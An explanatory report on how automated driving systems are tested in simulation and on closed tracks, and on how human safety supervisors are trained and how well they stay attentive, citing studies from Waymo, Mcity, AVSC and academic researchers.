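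### Sampling dangerous cases more often

Most simulated crossings are uneventful, so counting failures this way wastes nearly all the runs. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 steps out late, and the software fails in a fifth of these cases and in no others. The overall probability of failure is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, the same 2 in 10,000 as before. But 10,000 ordinary runs contain only about ten such pedestrians, so it is largely luck whether engineers see no failures, two or five.

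They can instead make half the runs late steps. The 5,000 late runs produce about 1,000 failures, which is plenty to study. It would be wrong to report a failure rate of 10%, though, since the engineers have made the danger 500 times as common as it is in traffic. They correct for this by giving each run a weight:

weight = (probability of the case in traffic) ÷ (probability of the case in the test).

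For a late step the weight is 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. Adding up the weighted failures and dividing by the number of runs gives

1,000 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0002,

which is the right answer. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The typical error of the estimate falls from about 70% to about 3%, and to match that with ordinary sampling the engineers would need some 5.6 million runs.

The method depends on knowing how often the dangerous case occurs. If engineers assume that pedestrians step out late once in 1,000 crossings but the true rate is once in 500, the estimate will be half what it should be. Engineers also have to guess correctly which situations are dangerous. If the software fails for people with pushchairs and the test never includes them, weighting the results cannot account for those failures.

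Adaptive sampling uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones, favouring scenarios similar to those where the software performed poorly. This makes it good at finding new failures. Kusano and colleagues decided against it for this test because each software release would be tested on different scenarios, so engineers could not easily tell whether a new release was better than the old one. They use other simulations to look for unknown failures. A developer needs both a fixed set of scenarios for comparing releases and a search that adapts to each release to find new failures.

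### Reconstructed fatal crashes

Past crashes are another source of dangerous cases. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) tested Waymo's software in simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler. According to Waymo's *replaying real life* (2021), the company collected every fatal crash in the city from 2008 to 2017, removed those in conditions where its cars did not operate, reconstructed the rest and simulated what its software would have done. Claims Journal's *Alphabet’s Waymo Says Its Tech Would Avoid Fatal Human Crashes* (2021) reports that 72 crashes remained after those exclusions, 20 of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist.

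9to5Google reports that the software avoided the crash in all 52 simulations in which it replaced the driver who had started it. When it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake, it prevented 82% of the crashes. The only crashes it neither avoided nor made less severe were those in which another vehicle hit it from behind.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. A driver who starts a fatal crash has often been speeding or has run a red light, and software that obeys the rules avoids such a crash simply by not starting it. The 82% is better evidence of skill, although an attentive human would also do well here. In later work that Kusano and colleagues cite, the model of the attentive driver prevented 84% of the serious injury risk in reconstructed fatal crashes when it was the one responding. (This measures injury risk rather than crashes, so the two percentages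 cannot be compared directly.)

The larger problem is that the study selected only situations in which humans failed. An ADS could avoid a crash in every one of them and still brake for a shadow on a motorway, or fail to recognise a person whom any human driver would have seen. Crashes of that kind are missing from the study because no human had them. The sensor data were also synthetic, and Waymo was testing its own product.

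### How engineers check the simulator

A simulator can miss failures that occur in the real system, or produce failures that don't occur in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error false confidence and the second a false alarm. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence can lead them to put a dangerous car on the road.

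The basic check on a simulator is to run the same scenario with the same software in the simulator and on a track or road, and compare the results. DGITM suggests physically testing a representative subset of the scenarios, since nobody can stage them all. Lujan Tutusaus, Flix Viñas and colleagues explain in *New Assessment and Testing Methodology for vehicle type approval* that the UN's assessment method for automated vehicles also uses physical tests to validate simulation tools.

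Engineers can measure the difference in several ways. They can compare sensor data, such as the number of laser returns from a dark coat, or the car's motion, such as its braking distance from a given speed. They can also compare the car's whole path, often using the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest lead that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other without either turning back. The most direct method is to check whether both runs passed or both failed. Two runs can have nearly the same braking distance even though the car hits the pedestrian in only one of them. Yet of the 235 studies in the survey by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, only 61 combined more than one of these kinds of measure, and 13 reported no evaluation.

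Before each launch of driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 of its scenarios on a test track with the software it intends to release. It requires at least as many collisions in the simulator as on the track, and in most runs the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one, which in practice means that it brakes no earlier. Any error should therefore make the software look worse than it is. This rule is sensible, but its first requirement compares only totals, so ten simulated collisions and ten real ones would meet it even if they happened in different scenarios. Waymo also ran the whole simulated evaluation about ten times with identical software, and the collision score for a group of scenarios changed by at most 1.5% in 95% of comparisons. This shows that the simulator is consistent, but it would not reveal a constant error.

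A developer also needs to state where the comparison stops being valid. Waymo's track runs use soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists because the car may hit them. Engineers learn little from these runs about conflicts with other vehicles, which made up 52% of the simulated scenarios. Similarly, a brake model checked on dry asphalt at 50 km/h is untested on ice or at 100 km/h.

### When the simulator and the real car disagree

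Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the gap between simulation and reality using a small-scale car on indoor tracks and a virtual copy of both. They tested a modular system, with lidar perception and separate planning and control, and an end-to-end system that steered from camera images.

Each system drove in up to four setups: full simulation, fully real driving, a real car whose software received only simulated sensor data, and mixed reality, which inserts virtual objects into the real sensor data. The table shows failures, meaning the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

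| Test | Real | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, same obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |

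On the same bend, the simulator was too easy for one system and too hard for the other. A developer could not have fixed this by multiplying simulated failures by a correction factor. The end-to-end system failed only in the simulator in the first room, and only in reality in the second.

To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, as did the simulated one. The failures had come from perception, and they did not appear in simulation because the simulator supplied clean lidar data. This real experiment shows the same kind of error as the tenfold one in the pedestrian example, except that here the simulated failure rate was zero.

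The samples are small, so a split as uneven as 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 would occur about one time in 13 even if the real and simulated cars were equally likely to fail. The car was also a scale model, and its results may not carry over to full-size vehicles. But the test with true obstacle positions makes chance a poor explanation for the difference, and mixed reality reproduced the real number of failures in every row. Real sensor data seem to have mattered more here than an accurate model of the car's motion.

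### Simulators that generate the street

Engineers traditionally build simulated streets by hand, like the scenery of a video game. A newer method reconstructs a real street from recordings, but the images degrade when the simulated car leaves the recording car's path. Since 2025, much of the work has gone into world models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of video to generate the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's movements.

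In February, Waymo (2026) announced a simulator built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model. It produces both camera and lidar data, and engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the other road users, partly by typing a request. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant. The announcement includes no figures for how closely driving in these scenes matches driving in real ones.

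Realistic pictures are not enough for a test, because the ADS may react to details that people don't notice. One of the more useful checks, in *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), compares a planner's output on real camera frames with its output on the simulator's versions of the same frames. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 metres, and the decision to go or stop agreed on 99.0% of frames. That is close, but the planner makes a new plan every 0.53 seconds in the closed-loop tests, so a 1% disagreement would mean roughly one mismatch a minute if the disagreements were spread evenly. The comparison also needs a real frame to start from, so it cannot cover scenes that the simulator has invented, which are the main reason for using a simulator.

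A stronger test would compare whole drives in the simulator with the same drives on the road, because small differences can build up. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) instead compares drives in two simulators, replacing a reconstruction-based sensor simulator with a generative one while keeping the driving policy, traffic and physics fixed. This isolates the effect of the sensor simulator, but agreement between them would not show that either matches the street. *X-World 1.6* (2026) mentions that road testers noticed better driving after the software was trained in its world model, but gives no road-test figures. Speed is also a limit, as *ZYT-World* (2026) generates four frames a second for seven cameras on two graphics processors, and a car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres between frames at that rate.

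World models also have few dangerous events to learn from, because such events are rare in real driving. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) lists 5.4 million driving samples in its training data but only about 78,000 samples chosen to teach physical cause and effect, including clips of vehicle collisions. A model trained on few crashes may generate realistic scenes until the moment of danger, then become unreliable.

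### Scenarios nobody wrote and physics nobody modelled

When a scenario is missing from the library, the calculated failure rate is the same as if the car never failed in that scenario. Waymo engineers reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each based on a moment when a supervisor had taken over on the road and the Waymo car was responding to somebody else's action. The scenario library did not cover 106 of them, or 25%, even though it drew on years of testing. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in a way the library did not include. A world model can generate scenes as unusual as an elephant, but somebody still has to think of requesting everyday events such as a car backing out of a driveway at an odd angle.

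Missing physics is harder to notice, because the scenario is in the library and the software passes it. The indoor car in the 2025 experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues turned less sharply to the left than to the right. Its virtual copy reproduced right turns almost correctly but made the radius of left turns 45% too small. The researchers suspect that the copy was calibrated on right turns. A simulated car with this error can steer left around an obstacle that the real car would hit, and it will do so in every run. The researchers found the error by sending the real car the same steering commands as the copy and measuring where it went.

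## Testing the whole vehicle on a closed track

On a closed track, or proving ground, engineers drive the complete, full-size prototype away from public traffic. The sensors detect real surfaces in real light, the computers run at their actual speed, and the brakes and tyres must stop the car's full weight, so engineers do not have to model any of these correctly. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, drove an automated Lincoln at a Californian test site and in a virtual copy of the site that included the bumps and cracks in the road. The virtual car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not fully capture the effect of a slight uphill slope.

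A track also lets engineers stage situations that are too dangerous or too rare to test in traffic. Waymo (2020) describes a 113-acre private site with high-speed roads, suburban driveways and a railway crossing. People there have jumped out of canvas bags and portable toilets at the roadside, lain on skateboards and thrown stacks of paper in front of the sensors. Waymo estimates that a car might drive hundreds of thousands of miles on public roads before encountering some of these situations.

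### One test, step by step

To simulate a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, engineers hide a soft dummy behind a van parked beside the lane. The dummy stands on a low platform that a belt pulls across the road. For example, the car might approach at 50 km/h, and the dummy might come into view two metres from the middle of the car's path. The engineers time the dummy to reach the middle of the path at the same moment as the car would if it did not brake.

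The dummy's speed then determines how hard the test is. The car in the simulation example brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds and needs about 18 metres to stop.

| Dummy's speed | Car's distance when the dummy comes into view | What this car can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre per second | 28 metres | Stops 10 metres short |
| 1.5 metres per second | 18.5 metres | Stops half a metre short |
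| 2 metres per second | 14 metres | Hits the dummy at about 27 km/h |

Engineers should set the pass criterion before the first run. Here they might require no contact at the two lower speeds and an impact below 30 km/h at the highest. They then repeat the test at each setting, because the same software can behave differently from run to run. In every run they record the positions and speeds of the car and dummy, the smallest gap between them, and the times when the software first identifies a pedestrian and when the brakes begin to act. If the car fails, these times help show whether it identified the dummy late or identified it in time but braked late.

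Timing the dummy accurately is difficult. If it starts 0.2 seconds late in the middle setting, the car is 2.8 metres closer when the dummy appears, and the car hits it at about 20 km/h although nothing is wrong with the car. Fremont and colleagues' platform could not start automatically at a set distance, and people judging the distance by eye were too inaccurate. Instead, they began a countdown when the car moved off and started the dummy by hand when the countdown ended.

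### Results from two test sites

In the Californian test, a pedestrian hesitates while crossing as the car turns right. Fremont and colleagues first ran 1,294 variations in simulation, and the car came too close to the pedestrian in 2% of them. They then ran seven of the variations on the track: two that had failed in simulation (F), three that had passed but lay near failures (M), and two that had passed comfortably (S). A run passed if the centre of the car stayed more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian.

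| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Failed track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.2 m | 2.1 to 6.2 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.9 m | 1.6 to 3.2 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.1 m | 7.2 to 7.9 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.8 m | 3.4 to 14.4 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.9 m | 1.9 to 6.4 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.5 m | 2.8 to 8.5 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 6.0 m | 6.4 to 9.0 m | 0 of 2 |

Simulation was a useful guide to where the car would fail, since five of the six failures came from the two cases it had picked out. But running each case only once would have been misleading. F1 had two clear passes and a collision, and a team that stopped after the first run of M3 would have seen only its near miss. Some of this variation probably came from starting the dummy by hand.

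The distance to the dummy was measured from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres behind the front bumper. As a result, the recorded distance never fell below 2.06 metres in the collision. In another run, it fell to 1.58 metres without contact. Measuring the gap between the surfaces of the car and the dummy would have correctly shown that the car came closer in the collision.

The engineers could also see from the logs what to repair. Before the collision, the software had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the other failures, it had switched back and forth between yielding and going first, and in the remaining one it had wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The software dated from January 2019, so its failure rate is weak evidence of how current systems perform.

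In a more recent study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a Tesla Model 3 at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. The car ran version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance product that the driver has to supervise. The researchers staged two scenarios at about 20 mph, one with an oncoming vehicle turning left across the Tesla's path and one with a child crossing away from a crosswalk. Robotic platforms carried a dummy vehicle and a dummy child, and adjusted their movement to the Tesla's position, which a precise satellite receiver on the car reported. The receiver sent no data to Full Self-Driving, which had to detect the dummies without it.

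The researchers chose five cases for each scenario, including at least one each at low, medium and high risk. They graded risk by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, compared with recorded human braking. In their worked example, a high-risk case demands harder braking than 99% of human drivers used. The Tesla passed all ten cases. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had already reported these results in an earlier paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

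The larger test set ran only in simulation and on different software, the open-source system Autoware. It covered 14 driving skills, with three runs of each case. Autoware failed a skill if it collided even once, and it passed six. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it collided in 79% of the runs where the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. Track tests that staged only crosswalk crossings would not have revealed this problem.

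### What 30 clean runs can show

Suppose the car passes the van test 30 times in a row. By the rule of three, its probability of failure in that scenario could still be as high as 3/30, or 10%. A car that fails one time in 20 has about a one-in-five chance of passing all 30 runs. After five clean runs, the exact upper limit is 45%. The Tesla would have had that many in each scenario if the researchers ran every case once.

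A car within the 10% limit could still be very dangerous. If the imaginary fleet of 20 test cars drives 4,000 miles a day and meets this situation once every 5,000 miles, a 10% failure rate would produce a failure about every 12 days. Establishing a much lower limit on a track would take too long. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people and half a day to set up their test, and another half day for about 25 runs. Even if the equipment stayed in place and the team completed 50 runs a day, establishing a limit of one failure in 10,000 would take 30,000 runs without a failure, or 600 working days. The developer would have changed the software long before the end.

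The limit also holds only for the conditions of the test, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that nobody can exactly replicate the environment on a proving ground. If a new software release does better on a cloudy day than the old one did on a sunny day, the weather may explain the improvement.

Failures are much more informative than passes. If the true failure rate were one in 10,000, a series of 30 runs would contain a failure only about 0.3% of the time. One collision with the dummy is therefore strong evidence that the rate is higher than that, while 30 passes barely support a rate that low. The passes do show that the real car can detect this dummy and stop for it, and they give engineers measured braking distances and detection times to compare with the simulator's.

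### Familiar tests and empty roads

Developers who know the test can tune the software to it, even without meaning to cheat. If the car fails to stop for the dummy, they might add recordings of that dummy to the training data, or lower the confidence score at which the software reports a pedestrian on that stretch of road. The car then passes the next run, but the software may be no better at detecting people. Commercial pressure also encourages this kind of tuning. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports that, according to practitioners at several companies, failed certification tests may have to be repeated or rescheduled, so it is important to diagnose and fix the problem quickly before the next attempt.

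Repeated attempts can make a car look more reliable than it is, even if nobody changes anything between them. A car that fails 10% of its runs has only a 4% chance of completing 30 clean runs in a row. If its developer may repeat the whole series ten times and report the best one, the chance rises to 35%. Testers should count every run and withhold some dummies, positions and timings until the software is final. Once engineers have used a withheld test case to repair the software, they need a new one for the next release.

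A track's other weakness is that it is nearly empty. Engineers can coordinate one dummy and two or three vehicles, but a busy junction has dozens of road users who react to one another. In about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, Liu and colleagues found that Autoware could freeze at a small roundabout after another car edged in and Autoware planned a new path. The freeze happened only when the two cars were in particular positions relative to each other, so a few staged runs would probably have missed it.

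Mcity can fill the track with virtual traffic by sending a real car information about simulated vehicles as it drives. When Liu and colleagues tried this with a Lincoln running Autoware, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still collided with it. The researchers had bypassed perception by giving the software the exact positions of the virtual cars. The run therefore tested planning and real braking in dense traffic, but not real sensing, which is one of the main reasons for using a track. Mcity's system can also insert virtual cars into the camera images, which would test more of the software, although the inserted cars would still be artificial.

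### Causing faults in a moving car

Fault injection on a bench shows whether the computers detect a fault, while testing the whole vehicle on a track shows where the car ends up. Waymo, for example, has described backup steering and brakes, and a second computer that brings the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. To test this on a track, engineers could cut the main computer's power in a bend at 50 km/h, then measure how long the second one takes to respond and how far the car strays from its lane. If the changeover takes half a second, the car travels about seven metres before anything corrects its course.

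Delays are worth testing in difficult scenarios. Delaying the brake command by 0.3 seconds adds about four metres to the stopping distance. This might look harmless on an empty straight, but in the middle setting of the van test it turns a stop half a metre short into a collision at about 25 km/h. Ordinary scenario tests won't reveal this. Kusano and colleagues left sensor failures and similar faults out of their collision tests, and Waymo examines them separately.

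*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives a rare account of sensor faults on a real automated vehicle. The researchers first simulated each fault in 100 scenarios and recorded safety violations, which included collisions, blocking traffic and failing to arrive. On average, tilting the camera caused a violation in fewer than one scenario, while tilting the lidar caused violations in 95. The researchers then covered part of the real camera's lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted or moved the lidar, and shone a powerful torch at both sensors. For each fault, they tried to reproduce ten of the simulated violations, and repeated this five times with a new selection.

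On average, 60% of the violations recurred with the covered lens, 62% with confetti, about 80% with the displaced or tilted lidar, and 92% with the torch. Violations recurred most often under strong light because it disturbed both sensors at once, so neither could make up for the other. The study used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. Because it tested only cases that had already failed in simulation, it can show how many of those failures were false alarms, but not how many real failures the simulator missed.

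AVSC states that fault-injection evaluations should never take place on public roads. Its guide says this in advice on a trainee supervisor's first drives in traffic, but the reason applies equally to tests of the vehicle, because a deliberate fault on a public road endangers anyone nearby. On a track, engineers can start at walking pace with nothing in the way, and raise the speed or add a dummy only after the car has stopped safely.

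### Testing the car and training its supervisor

Supervisors train on the same tracks, sometimes facing the same faults. After the scripted exercises, AVSC has instructors introduce situations the ADS cannot handle, or run the ADS in a degraded state, so that the trainee has to take over.

A single run can hardly test both a trainee safety driver and the vehicle. Suppose an instructor disconnects the lidar as the car approaches a dummy. The trainee passes by noticing the problem and braking in time, while the vehicle passes by detecting the loss and stopping without help. Once the trainee brakes, nobody can observe what the ADS would have done next, and if the car stops by itself, the trainee doesn't get to practise taking over.

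A developer could therefore record 50 successful takeovers in 50 drills without ever seeing the car handle the fault. Similarly, 50 safe stops by the car would suggest that its fault handling works, but would not show that the safety driver was paying attention. Engineers need to test the vehicle in separate runs, in which a supervisor or a remote emergency stop intervenes only to prevent damage or injury, and they should count each intervention as a failure of the vehicle.

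## What supervisors are trained to do, and how well they do it

AVSC gives a supervisor the duties of anticipating an ADS failure and controlling the vehicle if one occurs. Controlling the vehicle is close to ordinary driving, which most recruits have done for years. Anticipating a failure is less familiar, since the supervisor has to watch the ADS drive well for hours and still notice when its driving gets worse.

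### From selection to supervised road work

Under AVSC's programme, applicants need a licence for the class of vehicle, at least three years' driving experience, and no serious violation, such as drink-driving or a hit-and-run, in the past three years. They also take a driving test and a drug test, and the company checks their criminal record. Interviewers look for people who are interested in new technology but expect it to fail.

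Basic training comes next and does not involve the ADS. Trainees begin in a classroom, then drive manually on a closed course, where they practise swerving around obstacles and regaining control afterwards. They learn how to stay alert and recognise when their attention is slipping. They also drive manually in or near the ODD to get used to its junctions, merging traffic and aggressive drivers. To move on, they must pass a written exam and show an experienced instructor that they can drive well.

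They learn about the ADS only after that. In the classroom, instructors explain each sensor's strengths and weaknesses so that trainees know when to trust the system less. Trainees also learn how to engage and disengage the ADS and how to tell whether it is driving. On the closed course, they do the scripted exercises and failure drills described earlier, and instructors add frequent exercises at random times to test their attention. A driving simulator can replace drills that might injure somebody, though it cannot fully reproduce the feel of the car. Trainees then take another written test and a closed-course assessment, and AVSC wants them to pass both before they go on public roads.

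The last stage of training is supervised work in traffic. Trainees may start as passengers or co-drivers, and experienced staff check their skills in increasingly complex surroundings. After qualifying, supervisors are periodically re-evaluated on their driving and their knowledge of the current hardware and software. Refresher courses let them practise skills they rarely use on the road, such as evasive manoeuvres. Supervisors whose skills have declined or who have been away from testing for a long time may have to repeat some or all of the training.

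The order is sensible, but AVSC sets no minimum training hours, pass mark, re-evaluation interval or maximum reaction time. One company could train its supervisors for a week and another for three months, and both could say they had followed the guide. A state official comparing them would have to ask for the exam results and, better still, for measurements of how their supervisors respond to failures.

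### Rules for the working day

AVSC recommends having at least two people in the vehicle during early testing. The supervisor concentrates on safety while a co-driver takes notes, watches the system's status and points out hazards. Each needs to know who is responsible for what, but either may speak up about a problem.

As a baseline, supervisors take a 15-minute break after every two hours of ADS operation. Companies should adjust this schedule to the difficulty of the roads, the maturity of the system and how rested the supervisor is, and supervisors should feel free to stop sooner. Companies also need a written limit on working hours. AVSC acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for supervisors and points to American rules for other transport workers, such as limits of 11 hours' driving for truckers carrying cargo and 12 hours' work for train crews. These rules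 are doubtful models because a truck driver steers throughout the shift, whereas a supervisor may go for hours without touching the controls.

The supervisor may not use a personal device while the vehicle is moving. The supervisor in the 2018 Tempe crash had done so. The co-driver may not use one while the ADS is driving, except for equipment needed to run or monitor the system. AVSC also prohibits eating, smoking and headphones, and limits conversation to the safe operation of the vehicle.

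Finally, the company should monitor and record the supervisor's state. Depending on the system being tested, the equipment should give immediate warnings about alertness, where the eyes and head are pointing, and whether the hands are near the wheel. If it gives no immediate warnings, staff should review the recordings periodically. AVSC insists that this equipment be mature, because a company should not test an unproven attention monitor and an unproven ADS on the same trip.

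### Why instructors need test results

Much of this programme works only if somebody has already tested the vehicle. Instructors must know what the ADS will do to run an exercise with a known outcome, and they can brief a crew only on limitations that someone has already found.

Suppose a test car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h and the ADS fails to brake. Assume that the supervisor, after recognising the failure, takes one second to decide what to do and press the brake. The car travels 14 metres in that second and another 14 metres while braking to a stop at 7 metres per second squared. The supervisor therefore has to recognise the failure at least 28 metres from the stationary vehicle to avoid hitting it.

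If track tests show that the ADS normally starts braking 60 metres away, the supervisor has 32 metres, or 2.3 seconds, to notice that it has not started. If it normally starts at 35 metres, the supervisor has only half a second. In that case, the instructor should teach trainees to brake early without waiting to see whether the ADS does, or engineers should make the ADS brake sooner. But if nobody has measured where the ADS starts braking, the instructor has no basis for deciding whether to teach trainees to wait for it or to brake early.

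A software update can change how the car behaves, so that what a supervisor has learned about it is no longer true. A supervisor who has learned that the car brakes at 60 metres may take over unnecessarily if the new version brakes at 50. If the new version is worse at detecting stationary vehicles, the supervisor may trust it too much. AVSC's pre-trip checks therefore include tests of the update and a briefing on what has changed, and the checks start again after any change to the crew, vehicle or trip.

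After each trip, crews report unplanned interventions and odd behaviour, and the company adds newly found limitations to the briefings for later shifts. The first crew has no such reports, so its list of limitations has to come from sub-system tests, simulation and track tests.

### The four parts of an intervention

To prevent a crash, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it means, decide to take over, and act. The times in this table are assumptions for an alert supervisor, chosen to show how far the vehicle travels during these steps.

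| Part | What the supervisor does | Assumed time | Distance travelled at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees the cyclist ahead and the car's unchanged speed | 0.5 seconds | 7 metres |
| Understanding | Realises that the ADS is not going to slow down | 0.5 seconds | 7 metres |
| Deciding | Chooses to brake | 0.4 seconds | 6 metres |
| Acting | Moves a foot to the pedal and builds up braking force | 0.6 seconds | 8 metres |

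The car covers 28 metres before it brakes properly and 14 more before it stops. A one-second glance at a screen just before the safety driver starts to respond adds another 14 metres.

Most takeover experiments measure response time from when an alert sounds, and ordinary drivers typically take a few seconds to brake or steer. If the automation fails without an alert, a driver must first notice the failure and understand what is happening. These experiments leave out much of the noticing and some of the understanding, but other studies give some idea of how well people do both.

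People tend to look at the road less when they are not driving. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers directed 75.4% of their gaze at the road in manual driving and only 41.2% in automated driving. That experiment involved tasks unrelated to driving, which a supervisor must not do, so the drop is probably smaller for test crews. In their own experiment, Cai and colleagues put 34 ordinary drivers in a simulated Level 3 car without such tasks. In automated mode, the drivers still looked for long periods at the tablet that displayed the system's status. An informative display may therefore draw a supervisor's attention away from the road.

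A person can watch the road without understanding the danger. *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (Xiang, Zhang and Yan, 2025) collected 277 online clips of automated cars making errors that did not lead to a serious crash, such as wandering in the lane or braking sharply for an obstacle. More than 400 people watched clips and judged the risk. Two-thirds failed to recognise a risky situation before the error occurred. The viewers also gave too much weight to how bad an outcome would be and too little to how likely it was. They were watching video, with nothing at stake and no training in the car's weaknesses, so a professional supervisor may well do better. But some of these errors would have been hard for anyone to foresee from the view through the windscreen, and a supervisor can anticipate them only by knowing how the software tends to behave.

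Deciding when to take over can be difficult even when the supervisor understands the situation. Taking over early is safer, but prevents engineers from seeing whether the ADS would have coped. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels seven metres in every half-second that the supervisor waits to see what the software does next. AVSC trains supervisors to take control before a situation becomes unsafe. Tesla seems to train one of its test teams differently. The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever*, which draws on a Business Insider investigation, describes a team called Project Rodeo that Tesla trains to push its driver-assistance software to the limit.

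### An experiment with silent failures

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) measured how people respond when nothing warns them. Twenty-four students and researchers aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and oversaw a car that repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. The car stayed at 50 km/h, and participants could only steer. In every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist as if its sensors had missed him, and hit him unless the participant intervened. The team had told participants that the system was still in development and might cause collisions.

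Each participant drove four times with each of two kinds of steering. In haptic shared control, the person and the automation turn the wheel together, and the person can feel how the automation is steering. In traded control, the automation steers alone until the person turns the wheel firmly enough to override it. Traded control is closer to how a supervisor takes over a prototype.

Participants reacted 1.33 standard deviations later under traded control than under shared control (p < 0.001). They also left less time before the car would have hit the motorcyclist and used more force on the wheel. Their hands were presumably more involved under shared control, so they could feel the swerve begin as well as see it.

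Part of the difference may come from how George and colleagues measured the reactions. Under shared control, they counted a response when the participant's force on the wheel opposed the automation's. Someone holding the wheel straight will oppose a car that starts to turn, perhaps before noticing anything. Under traded control, they counted a response only when the participant took control from the automation.

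Participants who reacted later reported a slightly stronger feeling of control, so a supervisor who feels in control is not necessarily reacting quickly. This is a problem for anyone who relies on supervisors to judge their own performance. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, and that people may feel more in charge when they make one.

The researchers call their findings preliminary. The experiment was also probably easier than a supervisor's job in one important way, because participants faced eight failures in about 14 minutes of driving and knew that failures were possible. A supervisor of a fairly good prototype might drive for two hours between breaks without seeing one.

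### Attention over a long drive

People tend to monitor an automated system less closely when it usually works. This is called automation complacency, and it appears in aviation and process control as well as driving. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) reviews decades of research on it and describes a case from Waymo itself. In 2012 and 2013, when Waymo was still Google's self-driving car project, Google lent early test cars to employees who had not helped develop the system. The cars could steer and control their speed within a motorway lane, but somebody had to watch them constantly. The employees received two hours' training on what the system could and could not do, and knew that cameras were recording them.

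The cameras still recorded participants using personal devices and taking their hands off the wheel for long periods. Some fell asleep for some time. By the end, every participant had shown clear inattention. Careless behaviour occurred in 11% of sessions shorter than 15 minutes and in 66% of those longer than 30 minutes, and this pattern appeared within two weeks.

The rise from 11% to 66% probably came partly from attention getting worse as the drive went on. Longer sessions also give people more time to make a mistake, but if lapses happened at a constant rate, the longer sessions would have had to last about nine times as long as the shorter ones to produce that rise. These were office workers in an early car, and Waymo has an interest in the conclusion because it used the experience to justify building cars that need no human driver. The trial is still good evidence that a short course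 and a camera do not keep ordinary people attentive.

Independent research also suggests that attention declines early. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people became sleepier, less vigilant and more prone to mind-wandering after as little as 15 minutes of automated driving. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) reports a test-track experiment that recorded electrical activity in the brain and also linked Level 3 driving with greater fatigue and too little mental work. If supervisors respond the same way, AVSC's baseline of a break every two hours could leave them supervising for an hour and three-quarters after their attention starts to decline.

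Rest alone may not solve the problem. Favaro and colleagues distinguish between fatigue caused mainly by poor sleep and fatigue caused by the task, and the two can add up. A well-rested supervisor can still tire of watching a car drive correctly. Sleepy people often look for something else to do, which may keep them awake but also distract them. Vigilance can fall well before a person feels sleepy, so a supervisor who honestly reports feeling fine may already be slow to notice a failure.

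Supervising also gets harder as the car improves, because a supervisor with less to do and less reason to expect trouble is more likely to become complacent. AVSC recognises this and recommends that shift rules and monitoring address it, but it recommends two-person crews only for early testing. Favaro and colleagues criticise a similar idea in SAE's J3018, that people testing late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training. These supervisors may have fewer software faults to learn about, but they have to stay alert through longer stretches when nothing happens.

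### What is known about professional supervisors

Most of the people in these experiments were ordinary drivers. In *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles*, LaCelle and Hill (2021) of MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, argue from earlier studies that untrained drivers make poor safety operators and that relying on a human to catch the system's failures is not enough. The first claim is well supported, but the second requires evidence about people who have been selected, have practised with failures and supervise as their job, and there is much less of that evidence.

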